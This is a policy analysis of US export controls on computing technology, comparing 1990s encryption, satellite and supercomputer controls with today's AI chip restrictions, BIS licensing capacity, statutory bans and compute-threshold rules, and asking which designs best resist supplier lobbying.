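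The free-speech argument came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program. He sued the government, arguing that people can read and discuss source code, so the US Constitution protects it as speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, though it later decided to rehear the case. Harris (2014), in a mailing-list post titled *On 40-bit encryption*, considers the lawsuit the main reason the government then relaxed its export controls.

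Besides the lawsuit, the controls faced pressure from industry and privacy groups lobbying Congress, where five committees had worked on a bill to loosen the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The administration opposed the bill but relaxed controls on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism remained excluded.

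*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw the new export rules issued in January 2000 as a victory. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun, which had wanted the change.

Foreign availability weakened the controls on encryption more than those on computers. A foreign programmer could write strong encryption without a factory, and anyone could copy it at almost no cost. Yet the controls outlasted the first good foreign products by several years, because intelligence and law enforcement agencies valued the restrictions. Companies won once the controls had become hard to enforce, and they had allies who cared about privacy rather than exports. Nvidia has no comparable allies when it asks to sell chips to China.

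### Satellites: a scandal reversed the industry's gains

In March 1996 Clinton moved control of commercial satellites from the State Department, which treated them as arms, to the more business-friendly Commerce Department. By then two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed, one with a Hughes satellite in January 1995 and the other with a Loral satellite in February 1996. Insurers wanted to know why, so both companies helped to analyse the failures. Commerce let Hughes share its findings under an existing licence, according to The Space Review. Knowledge that helps a country fix a space rocket may also help it improve its missiles.

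The story became public in 1998. In June the House set up a select committee under the Republican Christopher Cox, and in October Clinton signed the defence bill for fiscal 1999, which returned control of satellite exports to the State Department from 15 March 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China* shows that Congress acted before the Cox Committee approved its classified report on 30 December. The report found that Loral and Hughes had damaged national security. The companies denied breaking the law, but Loral later agreed to pay $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

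The scandal also slowed the computer companies' push for looser rules. According to *A Clash Over Export Curbs* (Stone, 1999), the Commerce Department told their chief executives in January 1999 that it would be inappropriate to press for changes just then. Their coalition had raised its lobbying budget for the year by half, to $1.5 million. The administration still raised the computer limits in July, less than two months after the public version of the Cox report appeared.

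Satellite makers fared worse, and they blamed the new rules for their falling market share. Via Satellite (2000) put the American share of contracts for large communications satellites at 75% in 1995–99 and 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The head of the Satellite Industry Association told Washington Monthly it was 42% for the first nine months. Breaking Defense cites later estimates that the share had dropped below 30% by 2008 and that American companies lost $21 billion in revenue over the decade to 2009.

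These figures are not strong evidence of how much harm the rules did. Customers order few large satellites, so if they bought 15 in seven months, a single contract would change the share by almost seven percentage points. Sources also differ on the starting point; The Space Review gives an average American share of 83% before 1999. European manufacturers were improving too, so American companies might have lost business under any rules. The $21 billion estimate comes from an industry association.

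The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Foreign customers had good reason to avoid American parts that might delay a launch or prevent them from using a cheap Chinese rocket, and the European company Alcatel began to offer satellites without American parts. But the availability of foreign alternatives did not persuade Congress to relax the rules quickly. At a House hearing in February 2012, an opening statement published by the Space Foundation (2012) still urged lawmakers to heed the lessons of the Loral case.

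The defence act for fiscal 2013 let the president return satellite export licensing to the Commerce Department, and the administration did so for most commercial communications satellites in 2014. Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China.

The 1998 act lasted because it took the decision away from the president. The 1997 computer law let presidents raise the limit as long as they reported their reasons, so they kept raising it even when auditors found those reasons inadequate. The chip measures in the 2026 defence bill could last or be loosened, depending on whether they fix a limit or only require a president to explain a change.

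### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

The main difference between then and now is the number of suppliers. In the 1990s, several American companies made fast processors, Japanese companies built supercomputers, and a determined buyer could link ordinary shop-bought computers. Nobody can build a leading AI cluster that way, because it needs advanced chips and memory from a handful of manufacturers.

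Foreign substitutes are also weaker, and Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls were helping to widen the gap. The industry's claim that customers can buy elsewhere was premature for computers in 2002, and it is less true of AI chips now. But officials can still believe it. In December 2025 they defended the H200 decision with a forecast of Huawei's production that later estimates did not support, much as their predecessors had relied on a forecast about Itanium servers.

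Like the older computers, AI chips are made in volumes that make it hard to check how buyers use them. Hamre argued in 1999 that officials could do this for a product made at a rate of ten a month, but not 100,000 a month. Nvidia is expected to make about 500,000 chips a month in 2026. Checks are more practical now because most of these chips go to large data centres instead of homes and offices. Smaller foreign buyers are harder to track, which is how smuggling became a serious problem.

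Consumer products may also become powerful enough to reach the limits again. In 2023 the TPP rules already covered a gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. The government kept the limit and restricted the card, whereas in 1999 it raised the limit to exempt the PlayStation. It could be stricter in 2023 because China had become a military rival. In the 1990s the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Meijer finds that a growing group in Washington had come to think looser controls would help preserve America's military lead by keeping its industry strong.

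Concentrated supply doesn't guarantee that a control will last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Cold War system through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. It finds that CoCom's growth over time weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Controls may also encourage the target country to develop its own products. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that this happened when the United States tried to restrict China's access to computer chips in the early 2000s. But more than 20 years later, China still could not make enough advanced AI chips to meet its own demand.

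## Which forms of compute-based governance hold up best under supplier pressure?

Limits that Congress writes into law hold up best once they are in force, because a supplier has to win a vote to loosen them. Case-by-case licences are the easiest to loosen, since a supplier may need to persuade only one or two officials. But statutory limits are harder to adopt and slower to correct when technology changes. Any rule that relies on suppliers to check compliance can also fail even if no one changes it.

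| Design | Who can loosen it | What officials need from suppliers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case licences | BIS, or the president through BIS | Details of the chip, buyer and use | BIS released the H20 and H200, but not Blackwell |
| Fixed performance limits | BIS, by issuing a new rule | Accurate chip speeds | Computer limits rose almost a thousandfold in ten years; the 4,800 line for AI chips has stood since 2022 |
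| Limits in statute | Congress | Advice on technical definitions | The 1998 satellite law held for about 15 years |
| Congressional review of licences | The president, unless two-thirds of both chambers object | The same details as for a licence | Congress failed to stop arms sales in 2019 |
| Know-your-customer duties | The agency that writes them, or a cloud company that checks carelessly | Customers' identities and plans | The federal proposal stalled |
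| Location verification | Nvidia, while its scheme is voluntary | Software and location data | Covers a small share of Nvidia's chips |
| Training compute thresholds | The legislature, though better algorithms erode them anyway | Developers' own counts of operations | Still in force, but they miss some capable models |
| Rules agreed with allies | Any government that stops applying them | Licence applications in each country | The ban on EUV machines for China has held |

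### Case-by-case licences

A company applies to BIS for a licence, stating what it wants to export, to whom and for what use. BIS can send the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which each recommend approving it, refusing it or returning it. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of the agencies. BIS then issues or refuses the licence, and may attach conditions.

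A supplier can try to influence most of these steps. The trade lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, advise exporters to make sure licensing officers understand how a sale would further current policy. This is legitimate, but it favours companies that can afford good lawyers. BIS can also remove licence conditions after the agencies have agreed on them. In June 2025 GAO reported that Defense Department officials had found seven licences where this had happened. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five and said those conditions were redundant or irrelevant. The Defense officials noticed the changes only while looking up precedents for new applications. GAO did not link the changes to lobbying.

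Licensing is most exposed to supplier pressure at the top of BIS. According to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, although his predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications. When companies complained about delays, he told them to call him. An official with that much control can resist a supplier as easily as favour one, but a supplier has only one person to persuade, and the public cannot see how it does so.

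Discretion has also worked against suppliers, as with the H20 in April 2025 and the Gulf licences. Because the Gulf licences came with investment conditions, officials had to negotiate each one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. They also had to weigh the risk of diversion against investment that other parts of the government wanted.

### Too few people to check the applications

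BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023. GAO found that the unit that handles them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The load therefore rose from about 114 applications per position to about 174. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

By April 2026 nearly a fifth of the unit's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences, TTNews reports. BIS processed 30,500 licences in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, according to a July letter from Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Staff losses are only part of the explanation. BIS paused licensing for months in early 2025, a government shutdown lasted 43 days, and a person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15%.

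A weak BIS both hurts and helps suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that slow licensing undermined American competitiveness, and its members waited an average of 76 days in early 2025 for licences to ship chips to allies. But overworked officers have less time to question exporters' claims, and long delays give companies a good reason to appeal to more senior officials.

The administration has requested a much larger BIS budget for fiscal 2027. The table combines overall budgets from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) with enforcement figures from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

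| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $414.2 million, 76% more than in 2026. Even the full budget request would be small compared with the resources of the companies BIS regulates, since Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter is almost 500 times the bureau's 2026 budget.

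Most of the new money would go to investigators. The licensing unit would gain only 38 positions, so BIS would improve more at catching smugglers than at judging applications. BIS also may not receive or spend all the money. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

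Expertise is another problem. The proposal described in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) would create technical advisory committees. These could help officers who lack engineering knowledge, but many of the best-qualified members would work for the companies that need licences.

More staff would not help if senior officials did not want to act. Former officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023, so the later nine-month gap stands out. Either a staff shortage or orders to wait could explain it.

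### A government that earns money from each sale

The 25% tariff on H200s bound for China brought in about $600 million in the autumn quarter of 2026, roughly two and a half times BIS's annual budget. The government now loses revenue when it refuses such a sale.

The earlier decision model can include this. Officials adopt a restriction if its security benefit, B, exceeds the expected loss of investment, p × L. If they also lose revenue, R, the condition becomes

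B > p × L + R

In the model's starting case, which uses invented numbers in billions of dollars, B was 10 and p × L was 8, so officials adopted the rule. Suppose the sales in question are worth 12 a year and the government takes 25%. R is then 3, which raises the right-hand side to 11. That exceeds B, so officials drop the rule, even though no supplier has lobbied anyone or threatened to leave.

The effect is probably smaller in practice. A few hundred million dollars is very little for the federal government, and no licensing officer's salary depends on it. The tariff also reduces the supplier's profit, which gives it less reason to lobby. The Treasury helped write the strict rule of November 2026, which suggests revenue did not dominate its thinking. The conflict would matter more if sales grew to the $50 billion a year that Jensen Huang once hoped for, because the government's share would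 then be $12.5 billion.

Fines create the opposite incentive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler put BIS penalties at $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But a single settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials was worth $252 million, so this income depends on a few large cases. An agency that needed fines to justify its budget might pursue rich American companies before small smugglers abroad.

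Private money can cause a similar conflict. Warren's letter connects the easing of controls on the United Arab Emirates with Emirati investments of hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. The order of events does not prove that the investments affected the decision, but it shows why licences that depend on one president's judgement are hard to trust.

### Fixed limits and limits in statute

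With a fixed performance limit, BIS chooses a number and the supplier calculates whether its chip exceeds it. Anyone with the datasheet can check the result, so suppliers have little room to negotiate over a particular chip. They instead lobby over where BIS sets the limit, or design chips that stay below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. They can also seek easier treatment for chips above it. BIS loosened the H200 controls without changing the 4,800 limit, which only determines whether an export needs a licence.

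Congress can take the decision away from BIS by putting a limit into law. Lawmakers and their staff write the definitions, often with technical advice from industry, and BIS applies them. Suppliers can press for a narrow definition, a waiver, an early end date or the removal of the measure before it passes. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip limits in the annual defence bill, according to Mills. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) also argued for leaving them out.

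Chip suppliers' efforts to stop new export controls seem to have failed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to other legislation. The package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both chambers still have to pass it.

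### One sale under two systems

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 100,000 of Nvidia's B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip, for $2 billion (an invented price). Assume the statutory ban covers the B30A and ends after exactly 18 months.

Under discretionary licensing, Nvidia applies to BIS. The chip scores above the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000, so BIS starts out expecting to refuse. Nvidia asks the president to change the policy. If he agrees, BIS can raise the ceiling in a rule that takes effect at once and approve the sale about two months later. If he refuses, Nvidia can try again after the next trade summit or the next Huawei announcement. With a 15% chance of success each quarter, its chance of winning at least once in six quarters is

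1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

Under the ban, BIS has to refuse even if the president wants the sale. To sell the B30A, Nvidia must persuade both chambers of Congress to amend the law, or persuade officials that the definition does not cover the chip. Its chance of success over the same 18 months might be 5%.

Nvidia needs Congress to act to lift the ban early, but as the end date approaches, the ban's supporters need Congress to renew it or it will lapse. Nvidia could then win if negotiators quietly left the renewal out of a larger bill, as they left out the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and the application would go back to BIS.

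The delay would still matter, because a B30A delivered in 2028 would be further behind the best American chips than one delivered in 2026. An end date also gives the Chinese company a reason to wait for Nvidia, whereas a permanent ban might make it commit to Huawei. In the meantime, it could apply to buy H200s, which BIS would still license case by case.

### Giving Congress a veto over licences

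Congressional review is weaker than a ban. BIS would notify Congress of a proposed licence, and members would have a fixed period to object. Because the president could veto their objection, a supplier with the president's support would need only 34 of the 100 senators to save the sale. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

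Review could still deter some sales by making them public. Members of Congress would learn from the notice who was buying and how many chips they wanted, and a supplier might not submit an application it would be embarrassed to defend.

### When the supplier is also the inspector

Know-your-customer rules and location checks rely on companies to find evidence against their own customers. Under a know-your-customer rule, an agency decides what cloud companies must ask. The company then identifies the customer and its owners, records how much compute the customer rents, and reports the customer or refuses to serve it. Suppliers can lobby for exemptions while officials write the rule, and afterwards a company can weaken it by asking few questions.

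The remote-access rule of November 2026 creates a similar duty for exporters that sell to data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they provide to Chinese-headquartered companies from the rest. Separate systems would be easier to audit, but an operator could use them to keep each site below the threshold.

Fines may be too low to make companies check carefully. Suppose a suspicious customer would bring a seller $500 million in profit and officials have a 20% chance of proving a violation. The sale would be unprofitable on average only if the fine exceeded $2.5 billion, about ten times what Applied Materials paid. Prosecution or a ban on exporting would deter the company more.

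With location verification, the supplier installs software on the chip, collects the results and decides which ones look suspicious. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to require location verification, after a long dispute over its feasibility. Nvidia's voluntary scheme gives the company an incentive to find only enough smuggling to appear responsible.

Officials could reduce this reliance by receiving the raw location data themselves and inspecting a random sample of sites. They would need more inspectors. BIS made 1,509 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, across all the kinds of products it controls.

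Independent auditors are another option. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and other uses, and that an auditor verify the figures. This would work best if a regulator chose the auditor, since a company that hires its own can replace one whose findings it dislikes.

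### How better algorithms erode compute thresholds

A legislature sets a training compute threshold, and each developer counts its own operations and reports if it exceeds the threshold. Developers can lobby for a higher threshold or a narrower counting method. A cloud company could check a developer's count against its own records, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to.

Even without lobbying, a fixed threshold covers less over time, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so a regulator relying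 on public estimates would have thought the 10^26 threshold covered models that were in fact below it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale to compare models over time, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is, after t years,

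10^26 ÷ 6^t

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, a tenfold drop in about 15 months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 since June 2026. This would make up for only 15 months of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the change might affect his own company more than most of its competitors.

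Some leading models may still exceed 10^26 despite the disclosure. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter worried that the disclosure undermined international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. Another replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models as compute gets cheaper and more developers can afford to exceed them. Epoch AI points out that regulators then have to supervise more models or raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103–306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the efficient, capable models.

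*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination, and updating the threshold over time. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also apply the same rules to a capable model that falls below it. This helps keep the rules from becoming outdated, but developers can lobby the officials who make these decisions.

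Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which captures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It accounts for better algorithms at that stage but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Regulators would also depend on developers to report it honestly.

Better algorithms should weaken chip controls less than they weaken thresholds for single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a country with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers. But better algorithms also help a country with few chips, so the same export limit holds it back less each year.

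### Rules agreed with allies

When several governments agree on a rule, each implements it under its own law, and a supplier applies for licences where it is based. Agreement weakens the common argument that a foreign competitor will take the sale if a supplier is barred from making it. It also gives suppliers several governments to lobby, any of which can weaken the rule.

The controls on ASML's EUV machines have held since 2019, helped by ASML's monopoly and its dependence on American parts. Agreements with more members and more suppliers have held up less well. In 2002, for example, the United States raised its performance limit for computer exports far above the one its partners kept.

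Such agreements need constant diplomacy, but TTNews reports that the BIS office for policy work with allies was empty in April 2026. Congress may instead rely more on pressure, using the MATCH Act to threaten allied toolmakers with direct regulation. China denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could offer reluctant allies trade benefits for staying out.

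### Rigid rules or discretion?

Supporters of rigid rules argue that a company cannot persuade an official to relax a limit that the official has no power to change. Companies can also plan for a clear number without hiring former officials to interpret it. But such rules become outdated, as both the computer limits of the 1990s and the 10^26 threshold have.

Defenders of discretion reply that officials can respond to new chips, new smuggling routes and the details of each buyer. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for replacing the Biden administration's country limits with what she called stricter, confidential requirements in individual licences, such as those for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A White House spokesman said the administration had ended the practice of "rubberstamping" decisions. Licence conditions can be stricter than a general rule, but outsiders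 cannot check confidential ones, and BIS has few people to enforce them.

How well a rule holds up also depends on how easily it can be changed. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, with one day's notice. China cited this "affiliates rule" when it widened its rare-earth controls in October, and the United States suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce. The rule was broad and left officials little discretion over whom it covered, but it lasted less than two months because the administration could suspend it on its own.

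The two approaches can work together if loosening a rule is harder than tightening it. Congress could set a limit with an annual review date, let BIS tighten it immediately, and require a vote before BIS could loosen it. Suppliers would object, correctly, that overly strict limits would then last longer. Only requiring the president to explain each change would be easier to pass, but the 1997 computer law did that and presidents kept raising the limits.
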